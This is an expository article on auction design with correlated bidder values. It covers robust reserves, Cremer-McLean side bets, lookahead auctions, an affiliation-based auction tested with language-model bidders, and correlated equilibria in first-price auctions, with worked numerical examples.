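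With n bidders, He and Li's best fixed reserve for uniform values is 1/(n + 1), which guarantees average revenue of n/(2(n + 1)). For any marginal distribution on values between 0 and 1, the best reserve is below 1/n, so it falls to zero as bidders are added. Myerson's reserve stays at 1/2, and in large auctions it can lose much more than it gains. With ten bidders whose values really are independent, it adds less than 0.0001 to average revenue, because somebody nearly always bids above it. But it cuts the guarantee from 0.45, with no reserve, to 0.363. He and Li's reserve of 1/11 raises the guarantee slightly, to 0.455.

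No auction can guarantee more than a single bidder's average value, here 1/2, because the bidders' values may all be equal. The second-price auction without a reserve approaches that limit as the number of bidders grows, so with many bidders it is close to the best auction for a seller who wants to guard against correlation. Bei and colleagues found that posted prices also approach the optimum when the bidders share a marginal distribution.

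He and Li (2022), in *Correlation-robust auction design*, proved that, under a condition on the marginals, a random reserve gives the best revenue guarantee among auctions in which only the highest bidder can win. With ten bidders whose values are uniform, it guarantees expected revenue of 0.475. For two bidders, Zhang showed that a reserve drawn uniformly between zero and the highest possible value gives the best guarantee among all auctions that make honest bidding optimal, including those that sometimes sell to the lower bidder. Zhang's result requires the marginal distribution to put enough probability on its highest value. That condition may suit markets such as online advertising, where a few very valuable items make up much of the total value.

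### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Gravin and Wang call results of this kind "rather pessimistic". The worst joint distributions are often extreme, and a seller whose bidders are nearly independent gives up revenue for protection it doesn't need. In the example with two uniform values, the random reserve earns 0.380 if the values are independent, 9% less than Myerson's reserve of 1/2. He and Li suggest that future work should use milder restrictions, such as positive correlation between values.

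*On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2022) considers a seller who knows only that values lie between 0 and 1. It looks for the auction with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the average gap between the highest value and the seller's revenue. If values are independent draws from one unknown distribution, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.324 with two bidders and 0.290 with ten, and a second-price auction with a random reserve is optimal. The same auction remains optimal, with the same regret, if values can be affiliated and bidders are interchangeable. If any dependence is possible, the smallest worst-case regret is 0.368 for any number of bidders, the same as for a single buyer, because all but one of the bidders might value the item at 0.

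The figures also stay the same for mixtures, in which a hidden draw selects a distribution and the bidders' values are then independent draws from it. A fixed auction's regret under a mixture is the average of its regrets under the separate distributions, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The florists' bids across holidays and ordinary days form a mixture if the seller doesn't know the date. So do the values in the table of reserves above. Correlation did change the best reserve there, but that seller knew the marginals. Anunrojwong and colleagues' seller doesn't know them, and already guards against marginals so unfavourable that positive dependence can't increase the worst-case regret.

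If the dependence is weak, a seller may not need a special design. Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance*, proved that if bidders report honestly, an auction's expected revenue differs between two joint distributions by at most the range of possible revenues times the total variation distance between them. The proof pairs draws from the two distributions so that they agree as often as possible. Revenue is the same when the draws agree and can differ by at most the whole range when they don't.

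Myerson's example, in which each bidder's value is either 10 or 100, illustrates the bound. If the values are independent, the best reserve is 100, and it earns 75. The correlated distribution is at a distance of 1/6 from the independent one, so revenue with the same reserve can fall by at most 100/6, or 16.7. It falls by 8.3, to 66.7.

The bound is of little use when a few rare values are enormous. In Gravin and Wang's example, revenue can reach 10,000, so a distance of 0.01 allows an error of 100, nearly all the expected revenue. Their example is also far from independence, although every pair of bidders passes the test. Exactly one small buyer has value 1 in 99% of auctions, compared with 37% under full independence, so the distance is at least 0.62.

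A seller can also use past prices instead of estimating the dependence. *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (Tang and Wang, 2026) assumes that the seller knows the distribution of the second-highest value from past second-price auctions, but not who bid what. It still assumes independent values but lets bidders differ in unknown ways. A second-price auction with a suitable reserve then earns at least 58.6% of the best revenue guarantee, and all of it under a regularity condition.

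*Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also drops the independence assumption. If the seller knows only the average second-highest value, a second-price auction without a reserve earns exactly that amount under every joint distribution of values with that average. No other auction that lets each bidder take part without risking a loss can guarantee more, even if bidders use their beliefs about each other.

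If the seller instead knows only the average highest value, the best choice is a second-price auction with a random reserve, and the guarantee is lower. For values between 0 and 1 with an average highest value of 2/3, as with two independent uniform values, the guarantee is about 0.305, compared with 1/3 for a seller who knows the average second-highest value. The worst case for the 0.305 guarantee is that one bidder has an equal-revenue distribution and all the others have value zero. A seller who knows the average second-highest value can rule out this case, because they know how much competition to expect. The worst case is then a set of independent bidders with equal-revenue distributions, and even Myerson's auction would earn no more from them than the average second-highest value.

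## What a seller can gain by using the correlation

A seller who knows how bidders' values are correlated can learn about each bidder from what the others report. In theory, the seller can use this knowledge to capture the bidders' entire profit. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) extended their 1985 result and identified the exact conditions under which a seller can earn as much on average as if it knew every bidder's value.

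### Betting on the rival's report

The seller runs a second-price auction and attaches a side bet that every bidder must accept to take part. The outcome of a bidder's bet depends only on what its rival reports. Bidders with different values have different beliefs about the rival, so the same bet is worth different amounts to them. The seller sets the stakes so that each bidder's expected loss on the bet equals its expected gain from the auction.

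In Myerson's correlated table of 10s and 100s, a bidder's rival has the same value as the bidder with probability 2/3. A bidder with value 10 expects no profit from a second-price auction. A bidder with value 100 gains 90 when the rival has 10, which happens a third of the time, so it expects 30. Let a be what a bidder pays the seller if the rival reports 10, and b what it pays if the rival reports 100. The bet has to cost the low-value bidder nothing and the high-value bidder 30:

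(2/3)a + (1/3)b = 0

(1/3)a + (2/3)b = 30.

The solution is a = −30 and b = 60. Each bidder receives 30 when its rival reports 10 and pays 60 when its rival reports 100.

| Reports | Probability | Price of the item | Net side payments to the seller | Seller's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 | 1/3 | 10 | −60 | −50 |
| One 10, one 100 | 1/3 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Both 100 | 1/3 | 100 | 120 | 220 |

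The seller earns 70 on average, which is also the average of the higher value, so the bidders make no profit on average. The same auction without side bets earns 40, or 66.7 with a reserve price of 100. Honest reporting is still best for each bidder, because its report doesn't affect its own side bet.

With more possible values, there is one equation for each value a bidder might have and one unknown for each report its rival might make. The equations have a solution if the bidder's beliefs for different values are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2015), in *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, point out that a joint distribution picked at random meets this condition with probability one, and that the condition can hold even when the correlation is arbitrarily weak.

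A seller can sometimes earn more by letting the buyer choose between payment schedules that depend on an outside signal. *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, 2016) gives an example with a single buyer, whose value is correlated with a signal that is either 1 or 2. With probability 0.4 the buyer is sure the signal will be 1, with probability 0.4 it is sure of 2, and in both cases it values the item at 1. Otherwise it thinks the two signals equally likely and values the item at 2. A buyer who is sure will pay at most 1 on the signal it expects, so a single schedule that every buyer accepts can charge at most 1 on either signal, and revenue is 1. The seller can instead let the buyer choose between paying 1 on signal 1 and 3 on signal 2, or the reverse. A buyer who is sure picks the schedule that charges it 1, while the unsure buyer expects to pay 2 under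 both. Revenue rises to 1.2, which is the whole surplus.

### How the stakes grow

The same two equations have a solution for any nonzero correlation ρ between the two values. Each bidder receives 22.5(1 − ρ)²/ρ when the rival reports 10, and pays 22.5(1 − ρ²)/ρ when the rival reports 100.

| Correlation | Received if rival reports 10 | Paid if rival reports 100 | Revenue with side bets | Revenue with a reserve of 100 |
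|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 34 | 66.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.33 | 30 | 60 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 | 182 | 223 | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| 0.01 | 2,205 | 2,250 | 77.3 | 74.8 |

When correlation is weak, high-value and low-value bidders hold nearly the same beliefs, so a bet must be enormous to be worth noticeably different amounts to them. Arya et al. (2009), in *Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts*, note that the payments go to plus or minus infinity as the correlation goes to zero. At a correlation of 0.01, a bidder for an item worth at most 100 has to stake more than 2,000, and the seller earns 2.5 more than with a plain reserve price.

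At a correlation of exactly zero, all bidders share the same beliefs, so the seller cannot use bets to tell them apart. The best possible revenue then drops from nearly 77.5 to 75. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010), in *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, call the independent case a "singularity" for this reason. Taken literally, Cremer and McLean's theorem implies that Myerson's auction is optimal only in a case that almost never arises.

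### Why nobody runs these auctions

Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, quotes Cremer as admitting that he would not use such an auction to sell something of his own. Cremer added that the size of the payments does not adequately explain why sellers avoid these auctions, since some markets with strongly correlated values still use first-price auctions. In the table, the stakes at a correlation of 0.5 are well below the value of the item.

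**Limited liability and risk aversion.** Amarante credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders' losses are limited or they dislike risk. Suppose that at a correlation of 1/3, no side payment can exceed 20. A bet that is fair for the low-value bidder then pays out 10 or costs 20, and takes only 10 of the high-value bidder's expected profit of 30. Revenue is 50, less than the 66.7 the seller could earn from a reserve alone. A risk-averse bidder with value 10, who has nothing to gain from the auction, would refuse even the fair bet unless the seller paid it to accept. The bets also require losers to pay, which Papadimitriou and Pierrakos stress is impractical where bidders can easily walk away afterwards.

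The bets make the auction vulnerable to collusion, because each bidder's report determines the outcome of its rival's bet but not its own. If two bidders agree always to report 10, each collects 30 from its bet and one of them buys the item for 10, so the seller loses 50 every time. In an ordinary second-price auction, the seller would still receive 10 under the same agreement.

The seller has to know the bidders' beliefs precisely. If a bidder with value 10 thinks the rival has the same value with probability 0.6, not the 2/3 the seller assumed, he expects to lose 6 on the bet and stays away. Errors cost bidders more when the stakes are larger. At a correlation of 0.01, the stakes are so large that misjudging that probability by half a percentage point can cost the low-value bidder 22.

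The side bet separates bidders by their beliefs, so it helps only if each belief goes with a single value. If a collector with value 50 and another with value 80 have the same beliefs about their rivals, any bet is worth the same to both. Albert and colleagues showed in their 2015 paper that the seller can then do no better than sort bidders by belief and set the best reserve price for the values within each group. The seller sorts them with a scoring rule, a payment that rewards people for stating their true probabilities. According to *Elicitability* (2025), Cremer and McLean did not use a standard scoring rule because it gives little control over what each bidder expects to receive. Albert and colleagues adjust the rule so that a bidder who states its beliefs honestly expects to receive zero, then scale it up until lying costs more than any item could be worth.

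In a simulation of one buyer with 50 possible values and an outside signal, the seller took the whole surplus when each belief the buyer could hold about the signal matched only one value. As more values shared each belief, the gain soon disappeared, and the seller earned about 55% of the surplus, the same as with a single reserve price.

Cremer and McLean's condition holds for nearly every joint distribution with a fixed, finite number of types, where a type is a bidder's value and beliefs. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this result depends on fixing the number of types, which excludes mixtures of several distributions. Whether full extraction is typical therefore depends on which distributions one counts, as de Castro found for the ranking of auction formats.

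**Payments that depend on bids alone.** Two bidders with the same value and different beliefs would bid the same in any ordinary auction. Cremer and McLean's seller tells them apart by also asking them to choose a bet. In general, this seller lets each bidder's payment depend on which bets its rivals chose. Amarante proved that if payments can depend only on bids, full extraction requires that a bidder's value determines its beliefs. The example with 10s and 100s meets this condition, but most information structures don't.

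Some later work answers the objection about the exact prior. Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017), in *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms*, let the seller use an imprecise estimate of the distribution. In their experiments, this could earn significantly more than traditional designs when the buyer's value was correlated with a signal that outsiders can verify. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) describes two distributions for which no single auction can earn much from side bets under both. But *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) reports that Fu and colleagues showed in 2021 how a seller who also sees samples from the true distribution can aim for the full surplus under every candidate distribution at once. The seller makes the payments depend on the samples, as it would on a rival's report, rather than using them to estimate anything.

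### Selling only to the highest bidder

All the side-bet schemes sometimes make bidders pay more than the item is worth to them. If no bidder may ever lose money by taking part, the seller generally cannot extract the full surplus, but can still use rivals' reports to help choose a price.

Amir Ronen proposed the lookahead auction in 2001. As Feldman, Gravin and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Lookahead Auctions with Pooling*, the price rises until one bidder remains. The seller then makes that bidder a final offer at the price that earns the most on average, given the losers' values and the fact that the remaining bidder's value is higher. If the bidder refuses, the item goes unsold. Every bidder does best by being honest, because losers never get the item and the last bidder's own value doesn't affect the price it is offered.

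In the example where two uniform values are identical half the time and independent otherwise, the seller should offer the winner the item at 1/2 if the loser's value is below 0.19. If the loser's value is higher, the seller should charge that value, because the two values may well be equal, in which case a higher price would lose the sale. This rule earns 0.439 in expectation, compared with 0.422 for the best fixed reserve and 0.396 for Myerson's reserve of 1/2. The total surplus is 0.583.

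Ronen proved that the lookahead auction earns at least half as much as the best auction in which honesty is always optimal and nobody pays more than their value, whatever the correlation. The best auction's revenue consists of what it collects from the highest bidder and what it collects from everyone else. The lookahead auction earns at least the first amount, because it makes the best possible offer to the highest bidder. The second amount is at most the average second-highest value, because the others never pay more than their values. The lookahead auction earns at least that too, since it could charge the second-highest value and be sure of a sale. It therefore earns at least half the total. The argument fails if losers can be made to pay, as in Cremer and McLean's auction.

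Feldman and colleagues give an example in which the lookahead auction loses nearly half the revenue. One bidder always values the item at 1. The other values it at 1.01 with probability 0.99 and at 100 with probability 0.01. The best auction offers the item to the second bidder at 100 and, if refused, sells it to the first at 1, for an average of 1.99. The lookahead auction can sell only to the second bidder, so it earns at most 1.01 on average. The values in this example are independent, so the loss doesn't come from correlation. If the seller may treat a range of values as equal while the price rises, the guaranteed share of the best auction's revenue improves to 4/7 for independent values but stays at 1/2 for correlated ones.

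Another improvement is to run the best auction among the k highest bidders, but correlation limits how much this can earn. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2010), in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy*, showed that it earns at least 60% of the optimum when k = 2, and later work raised the figure to 62%. As k grows, the guarantee approaches e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and *Revenue Loss in Shrinking Markets* (2017) showed that this limit is tight. Excluding only the lowest of many bidders can therefore lose more than a quarter of the optimal revenue, because the others' reports may reveal more about the lowest bidder's value than about anyone else's.

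The guarantee of half is also relative to auctions in which honesty is optimal whatever the rivals report. If the seller keeps reports secret, honesty needs to be optimal only on average. *The Value of Information Concealment* (2017) shows that secrecy can multiply revenue by any factor if the seller may pay bidders or if the distribution is irregular. If the distribution is regular and the seller can't pay bidders, the lookahead auction still earns at least a fifth of the best revenue possible with secrecy.

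### Computing the best auction

In a deterministic auction where no bidder pays more than its value, each bidder faces a price that depends on its rivals' values, and the prices must be set so that at most one bidder is willing to accept at a time. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos calculate how much the seller gains by selling to a given bidder at a given combination of values. The problem is then to pick the most valuable set of sales that don't conflict. With two bidders, every conflict is between a sale to one and a sale to the other, so a fast algorithm exists. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, and so is getting within about 0.05% of the best revenue.

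Randomising makes the problem easier. Dobzinski and colleagues treat each bidder's chance of winning and expected payment, at every combination of values, as unknowns in a linear program. The constraints are that the chances add up to at most one, that no bidder gains by misreporting, and that a bidder with value zero pays nothing. Computers solve linear programs quickly relative to their size, but this one grows with the number of combinations of values, which soon becomes enormous as bidders are added. Running the program only for the k highest bidders avoids this but loses some revenue, as described above.

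Dobzinski and colleagues proved that with two bidders, every randomised auction is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic ones, so randomising adds no revenue. With three bidders it can add some, and the gain in their example is 0.1%. They also proved that the best deterministic auction always earns at least 60% as much as the best randomised one.

### Ranking bidders by what their rivals reveal

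Researchers have recently tried to simplify the correlated problem by restricting the joint distribution. Sheng and Guo (2026), in *Beyond Independent Values*, designed an auction called AffMyerson for the sponsored slot in a chatbot's answer. The advertisers all read the same conversation, so their values tend to rise and fall together. AffMyerson keeps Myerson's rules for choosing the winner and the price, but ranks bidders by a conditional virtual value. It calculates this, as Zhang does, from the distribution of a bidder's value given the other bids.

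Sheng and Guo assume that values are jointly normal, which gives the conditional virtual value a simple formula:

ψ = v − σR((v − μ)/σ).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the bidder's value given its rivals' bids, and R is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a given number, divided by the variable's density at that number. In one of their examples, two brands' values average 45 and 35 cents, with standard deviations of 13 and 12 and a correlation of 0.7. If the second brand bids 61 cents, the mean of the first brand's value rises from 45 to 64.7 cents and its standard deviation falls from 13 to 9.3. The first brand then needs to bid about 66 cents to win, compared with 63 if the seller ignores the correlation. Averaged over all bids, the seller gains 1.9 cents, or 5.4%, by using the correlation.

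The design requires affiliation, which for normal values means that no two bidders' values are negatively correlated once the other values are held fixed. Raising a bid then raises the bidder's own virtual value and never anybody else's, so a winner who bids more still wins. This holds for any estimate in the family, however inaccurate. A bad estimate can therefore reduce revenue but can't give bidders a reason to lie, whereas in Cremer and McLean's auction it can make them stay out.

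Sheng and Guo tested the auction on bids from language-model agents, each acting for a brand. GPT-4o mini wrote 600 shopping conversations and also chose the bids. The agents received a demand signal that was not available to the auction. With two brands, bids on the same conversation had a correlation of 0.66.

| Auction | Average revenue (cents) |
|---|---|
| Second-price, no reserve | 28.39 |
| Myerson's auction, as if values were independent | 34.66 |
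| Second-price with a tuned reserve of 32 cents | 35.62 |
| Lookahead | 35.67 |
| Neural auction trained on the same bids | 37.43 |
| AffMyerson | 37.84 |

AffMyerson earned 9.2% more than Myerson's auction run as if values were independent, and 6.2% more than a second-price auction with a tuned reserve. Adding the reserve to a plain second-price auction captured about three quarters of AffMyerson's gain over it. AffMyerson sold the slot in 89.8% of auctions, compared with 69.7% for the independent version of Myerson's auction, so it didn't earn more by holding out for higher prices.

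To check that correlation caused the gain, Sheng and Guo shuffled one brand's bids among the scenarios for each conversation, which left each brand's distribution unchanged. The gain over Myerson's auction disappeared when the correlation reached zero, and the gain over the tuned reserve was statistically significant only above a correlation of about 0.3. Adding heavy noise to the estimated means turned a 6.4% gain over the independent version into a 4.3% loss.

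Sheng and Guo also tested 580 real search queries from Amazon and Microsoft datasets, and the gain over Myerson's auction was 4.5%. Language-model agents again supplied all the bids. They say that no public dataset records real bids by several advertisers for the same slot.

### Learning the auction with neural networks

Without a restriction such as affiliation, ranking bidders by their conditional virtual values can make honest bidding no longer optimal, because a higher bid may also raise a rival's virtual value and cause the bidder to lose. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, train a very small neural network to imitate this ranking. The network is too simple to copy the fine detail where these failures occur. An exact optimisation program then searches for any remaining case in which raising a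 bid turns a winner into a loser. If it finds one, they retrain the network on that case or raise the winner's price enough to remove the problem.

Guo and colleagues compared revenue with what the unrestricted ranking would earn if everyone were honest, which no honest auction can exceed. On 17 synthetic distributions with two bidders, their auction fell short of this bound by 0.26% on average, compared with 4.3% for Myerson's auction run as if values were independent and 4.2% for a second-price auction with the best reserve. With five bidders, the shortfalls were 0.87% for their auction and 2.4% for each of the others. Computing the best auction is hard in the worst case, but near-optimal auctions were easy to find here, and their advantage over the two simpler auctions was smaller with more bidders. Across all their experiments, they used 65 distributions, three of which they built from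 real bids on eBay, in Ethereum block auctions and in the PJM electricity market in the United States.

These methods still charge only the winner. In *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) use something closer to Cremer and McLean's side payments, but look for payments that never leave a bidder worse off. They start from affine maximizer auctions, which extend the second-price auction to several items by giving bidders weights and adding bonuses to particular allocations. In these auctions, a bidder's price can rise with its rivals' values but never fall, which limits the seller's revenue when values are negatively correlated. For example, if two bidders' values always add up to 1, the seller should charge the winner 1 minus the loser's value, a price that falls as the loser's value rises.

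Sun and colleagues therefore add a payment that depends only on the rivals' bids. The ideal payment is the smallest profit the bidder could be making, given those bids. In the example, if the rival's value is 0.2, the winner of a second-price auction must have value 0.8 and a profit of 0.6. The seller therefore adds 0.6 to the price of 0.2. Revenue averages 3/4, which is the whole surplus, compared with 1/4 for the second-price auction alone and 1/2 with a reserve price of 1/2.

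All the experiments used simulated values. In one, two bidders competed for two items, and a random total value for each item was split between them, so a larger share for one meant a smaller share for the other. The new auction earned 0.853, compared with 0.748 for a standard affine maximizer auction, but left a bidder with a loss in 2% of cases. Letting such a bidder withdraw without paying removed the losses and kept honest bidding optimal, but reduced revenue to 0.826. With five bidders, five items and a more even split, the revenue gain with withdrawal allowed was under 1%.

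Rules that set one bidder's price from another's bid give bidders a reason to coordinate, and Sun and colleagues warn that theirs may encourage collusive rings. Sheng and Guo raise the related concern that when an auction uses past bids to set prices, an advertiser may bid low today to lower the estimate used to set its price tomorrow. They recommend averaging the estimates over several periods and limiting how much rivals' bids can change them. In their tests, these changes cost little or no revenue.

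## Shared signals and correlated equilibria in first-price auctions

Bidders with independent values can still submit correlated bids. Suppose two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 watch the same coin toss and bid half their values on heads and a quarter on tails. The seller receives 1/3 on average after heads and 1/6 after tails, so revenue falls from 1/3 to 1/4. But each bidder can gain by bidding more after tails. A bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.2 wins four times in five and earns 0.48 on average, while a bid of 0.25 would always win and earn 0.55. A shared signal can lower revenue in the long run only if bidders gain nothing by ignoring it.

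### Three kinds of correlated equilibrium

Game theorists describe such signals with an imaginary mediator, who draws a pair of bids from a joint distribution that both bidders know and privately recommends to each bidder its own bid from the pair. Let v be bidder 1's value and b its recommended bid. Let win(y) be 1 if a bid of y beats the rival's recommended bid, 1/2 if it ties and 0 if it loses.

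In a correlated equilibrium, no bidder gains by changing its bid after seeing the recommendation. For every recommendation b and every alternative y,

E[(v − b) × win(b) | b] ≥ E[(v − y) × win(y) | b].

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, or coarse equilibrium for short, a bidder who wants to deviate has to commit to one fixed bid before it hears any recommendation. For every fixed bid y,

E[(v − b) × win(b)] ≥ E[(v − y) × win(y)].

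Averaging the correlated condition over all recommendations, with y held fixed, gives the coarse condition, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. Coarse equilibria matter in practice because the average play of no-regret algorithms approaches them.

A Bayes correlated equilibrium allows for uncertain values. The mediator draws bids and values together, and the values must follow their given distribution. If t stands for whatever bidder 1 already knows about the values, then for every b, y and t,

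E[(v − b) × win(b) | b, t] ≥ E[(v − y) × win(y) | b, t].

The recommendation may now carry information about the item's value, which a bidder takes into account when considering a different bid.

To see the difference, suppose two bidders each value an item at 1, and both know this. The mediator always recommends the same bid to both, which is 0 with probability 1/4, 1/2 with probability 1/4 and 3/4 with probability 1/2. Each bidder wins half the ties. The average price is 1/2, so each bidder earns 1/4 on average by following the recommendations.

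| Recommended to both | Probability | Profit from always bidding slightly more than this | Profit from following, once told this | Profit from bidding slightly more, once told this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

No fixed bid earns more than 1/4, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a bidder who receives any of the three recommendations knows its rival received the same one, so it can nearly double its profit by bidding slightly more.

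The same bids can form a Bayes correlated equilibrium if the values are different. Suppose the item is worth 0, 1/2 or 3/4 to both bidders, and the mediator, who knows the value, recommends that both bid it. A bidder told to bid 0 could win for certain by bidding 0.01, but would pay 0.01 for a worthless item. The recommended bids have the same joint distribution in both cases, so we can't tell from the bids alone whether a bidder would gain by deviating.

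### When everyone knows the values

Suppose Alice values an item at 1, Bob values it at 2, both know this, and Bob wins ties. If they choose their bids separately, then for every price between 1 and 2 there is an equilibrium in which both bid that price and Bob wins. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, proved that a mediator who privately recommends bids to them can only add a random choice among these prices. For any number of bidders with known values, every correlated equilibrium has the same winners and payments as a random choice among pure Nash equilibria. The highest-value bidder always wins, and revenue is at least the second-highest value.

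Suppose, for contradiction, that the lowest price that ever occurs is below the second-highest value, and take a narrow band of prices starting at that minimum. Of the two bidders with the highest values, at least one wins no more than half of the sales in this band. Whenever the mediator recommends that bidder a bid in or below the band, it could bid just above the band instead. It would then win every sale in the band, at least doubling its wins there, and pay only slightly more for those it already won. If the band is narrow enough, the extra wins are worth more than the extra cost, so these prices cannot occur in a correlated equilibrium. The price is therefore never below the second-highest value. A bidder with a lower value than the top bidder could win only at a price equal to its own value, and the top bidder would then gain by offering a little more.

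A coin toss could therefore switch the price between 1 and 1.5, but it could never lower the price below 1. At a price of 1.5, Alice has to bid more than the item is worth to her, which is safe only because Bob always wins. Feldman and colleagues cite an earlier result that if nobody ever bids above their value, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to bid the second-highest value.

### How low the price can go in a coarse equilibrium

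This argument fails for coarse equilibria because a bidder who deviates must choose a single bid before seeing its recommendation, and a bid just above the low prices loses whenever the price is high. In the example with three prices, revenue is 1/2 although both bidders value the item at 1.

To find the lowest possible revenue for two bidders with value 1, let F(x) be the chance that the price is x or less, and let u be the profit of whichever bidder earns less. If that bidder always bid slightly more than x, it would win at least whenever the price is x or less, since its rival never bids more than the price. It would then earn about (1 − x) × F(x), which can't exceed u, so

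F(x) ≤ u/(1 − x).

Average revenue is the integral of 1 − F(x), so it is at least the integral of 1 − u/(1 − x) from 0 to 1 − u, which gives

R ≥ 1 − u + u ln u.

The item is worth 1 and somebody always wins it, so the two bidders' profits add up to 1 − R. The smaller profit is at most half of this, which means R ≤ 1 − 2u. The two inequalities together require ln u ≤ −1, so u is at most 1/e. The lower bound on R falls as u rises, and at u = 1/e it equals

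R = 1 − 2/e ≈ 0.264.

Revenue this low is possible. Let both bidders always submit the same bid x, drawn from the distribution

F(x) = (1/e)/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e,

and let each win half the time. Both bid zero with probability 0.368, and neither ever bids more than 0.632. Each earns 1/e, and a fixed bid anywhere in the range also earns (1 − x) × F(x) = 1/e. The pair's shared value had the same distribution in Syrgkanis's three-bidder auction.

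The example with three prices is a rough version of this equilibrium. A similar construction with eleven prices lowers revenue from 0.5 to 0.303, and revenue approaches 0.264 as the number of prices grows.

Feldman and colleagues proved that the lowest possible revenue is 1 − 2/e of the second-highest value, for any number of bidders and any values. They reduce the general case to two bidders by reassigning everyone else's wins to the two with the highest values. This can't lower what those two earn by following the recommendations, and it doesn't change what either would earn from a fixed bid, which depends only on the prices.

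Minimum revenue rises quickly with the number of bidders. If n bidders all value the item at 1, revenue is at least 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.594 for three bidders, 0.908 for five and 0.999 for ten. When n bidders share the benefit of a low price, each gets only 1/n of it, while a bidder who commits to a slightly higher bid gets all of it. Revenue also approaches the second-highest value when the highest value is much larger.

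A coarse equilibrium can also give the item to the bidder who values it less. Feldman and colleagues construct one in which Alice values the item at 1, Bob values it at 2, and the losing bid is always equal to the winning bid or just below it.

| Price | Probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Alice |
| 0.1 | 2% | Alice |
| 0.5 | 3% | Bob |
| 0.8 | 11% | Bob |
| 0.9 | 19% | Bob |
| 1 | 63% | Bob |

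Alice earns 0.038, and no fixed bid would earn her more than 0.037. Bob earns 1.016, compared with 1 if he always bid 1. The price averages 0.906, which is less than Alice's value. Alice wins 4% of the time, so welfare is 98% of the best possible.

In the worst coarse equilibrium, welfare is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible, but the known example relies on one player bidding more than the item is worth to them. Feldman and colleagues proved that if nobody overbids in this way, welfare is at least 81.4% of the best possible. The bound improves because a highest-value bidder with value 1 can then always win by bidding just above the second-highest value v, so they must earn at least 1 − v in equilibrium. In the worst case, the values are 1 and 0.726, and the higher-value bidder wins 32% of the time. The seller's minimum revenue is 26% of the second-highest value whether or not overbidding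 is allowed, because nobody overbids in the equilibrium that attains it.

### Signals when values are private and independent

According to Roughgarden and colleagues, Shuchi Chawla and Jason Hartline proved in 2013 that a first-price auction has only one Bayes-Nash equilibrium when bidders' private values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. In the example with two uniform values, bidding v/2 is therefore the only equilibrium, even if bidders may randomise or use different bidding rules.

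This explains why the coin toss can't work. Both bidders see the same result, which tells them nothing about values, so they face the original auction whether the coin lands heads or tails. That auction has only one equilibrium, in which each bidder bids half their value. A public signal unrelated to values can correlate the bids only if there are several equilibria, as there are for Alice and Bob.

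Private recommendations are harder to rule out, because each bidder can only guess what its rival has heard. Giuseppe Lopomo, Leslie Marx and Peng Sun studied this case for a bidding ring, a group of bidders who collude against the seller. Their ring asks two symmetric members for their values and recommends bids, but it can't force anyone to follow them. They turned the ring's problem into a linear program, as Born (2010) describes in *Collusion with Three Bidders at First-Price Auctions*. The unknowns are the probabilities of each pair of recommended bids, given the reported values, and the constraints require that members gain nothing by lying or disobeying. They found that the ring can't improve on ordinary competition, using a finite grid of possible bids and showing that the ring's best profit approaches the competitive profit as the grid becomes finer. Born extended the linear program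 to three bidders and again found no gain.

The ring fails because its designated winner has to bid low for the ring to make a profit. Suppose two members value the item at 0.9 and 0.6, and the ring tells them to bid 0.05 and 0. The second member can win by bidding 0.06 and earn 0.54. In a second-price auction, the first member could bid 0.9 and still pay nothing, and the second would have to bid more than 0.9 to win. Rings that can control their members' bids do much better. In a model by Preston McAfee and John McMillan, which Born summarises, only the member with the highest value goes to the auction. That member buys the item at the reserve price and shares the gain with the rest.

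Feldman and colleagues note that these results cover only symmetric bidders. When they wrote, nobody knew whether correlated equilibria offer more than ordinary ones if bidders' private values have different distributions.

### Signals that reveal something about a rival

Even when values are independent, a signal can lower revenue if it tells bidders something about each other's values. Azacis and Vida (2015), in *Collusive communication schemes in a first-price auction*, study two bidders with two possible values and a centre that knows both values and sends each bidder a private signal. They find that the signals can raise the bidders' profits only if the signals depend on the values.

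In the 2010 version of the paper, Azacis and Vida work out the case where each bidder's value is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. One type of scheme sends each bidder a signal that depends only on the rival's value. In the best scheme with two signals, a bidder whose rival has value 0 always gets the signal "weak", and a bidder whose rival has value 1 gets "weak" a third of the time and "strong" otherwise.

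| Signals | Each bidder's average profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.188 | 0.563 |
| Two, each based on the rival's value alone | 0.281 | 0.375 |
| Three, each based on the rival's value alone | 0.288 | 0.361 |
| Two, correlated | 0.300 | 0.338 |

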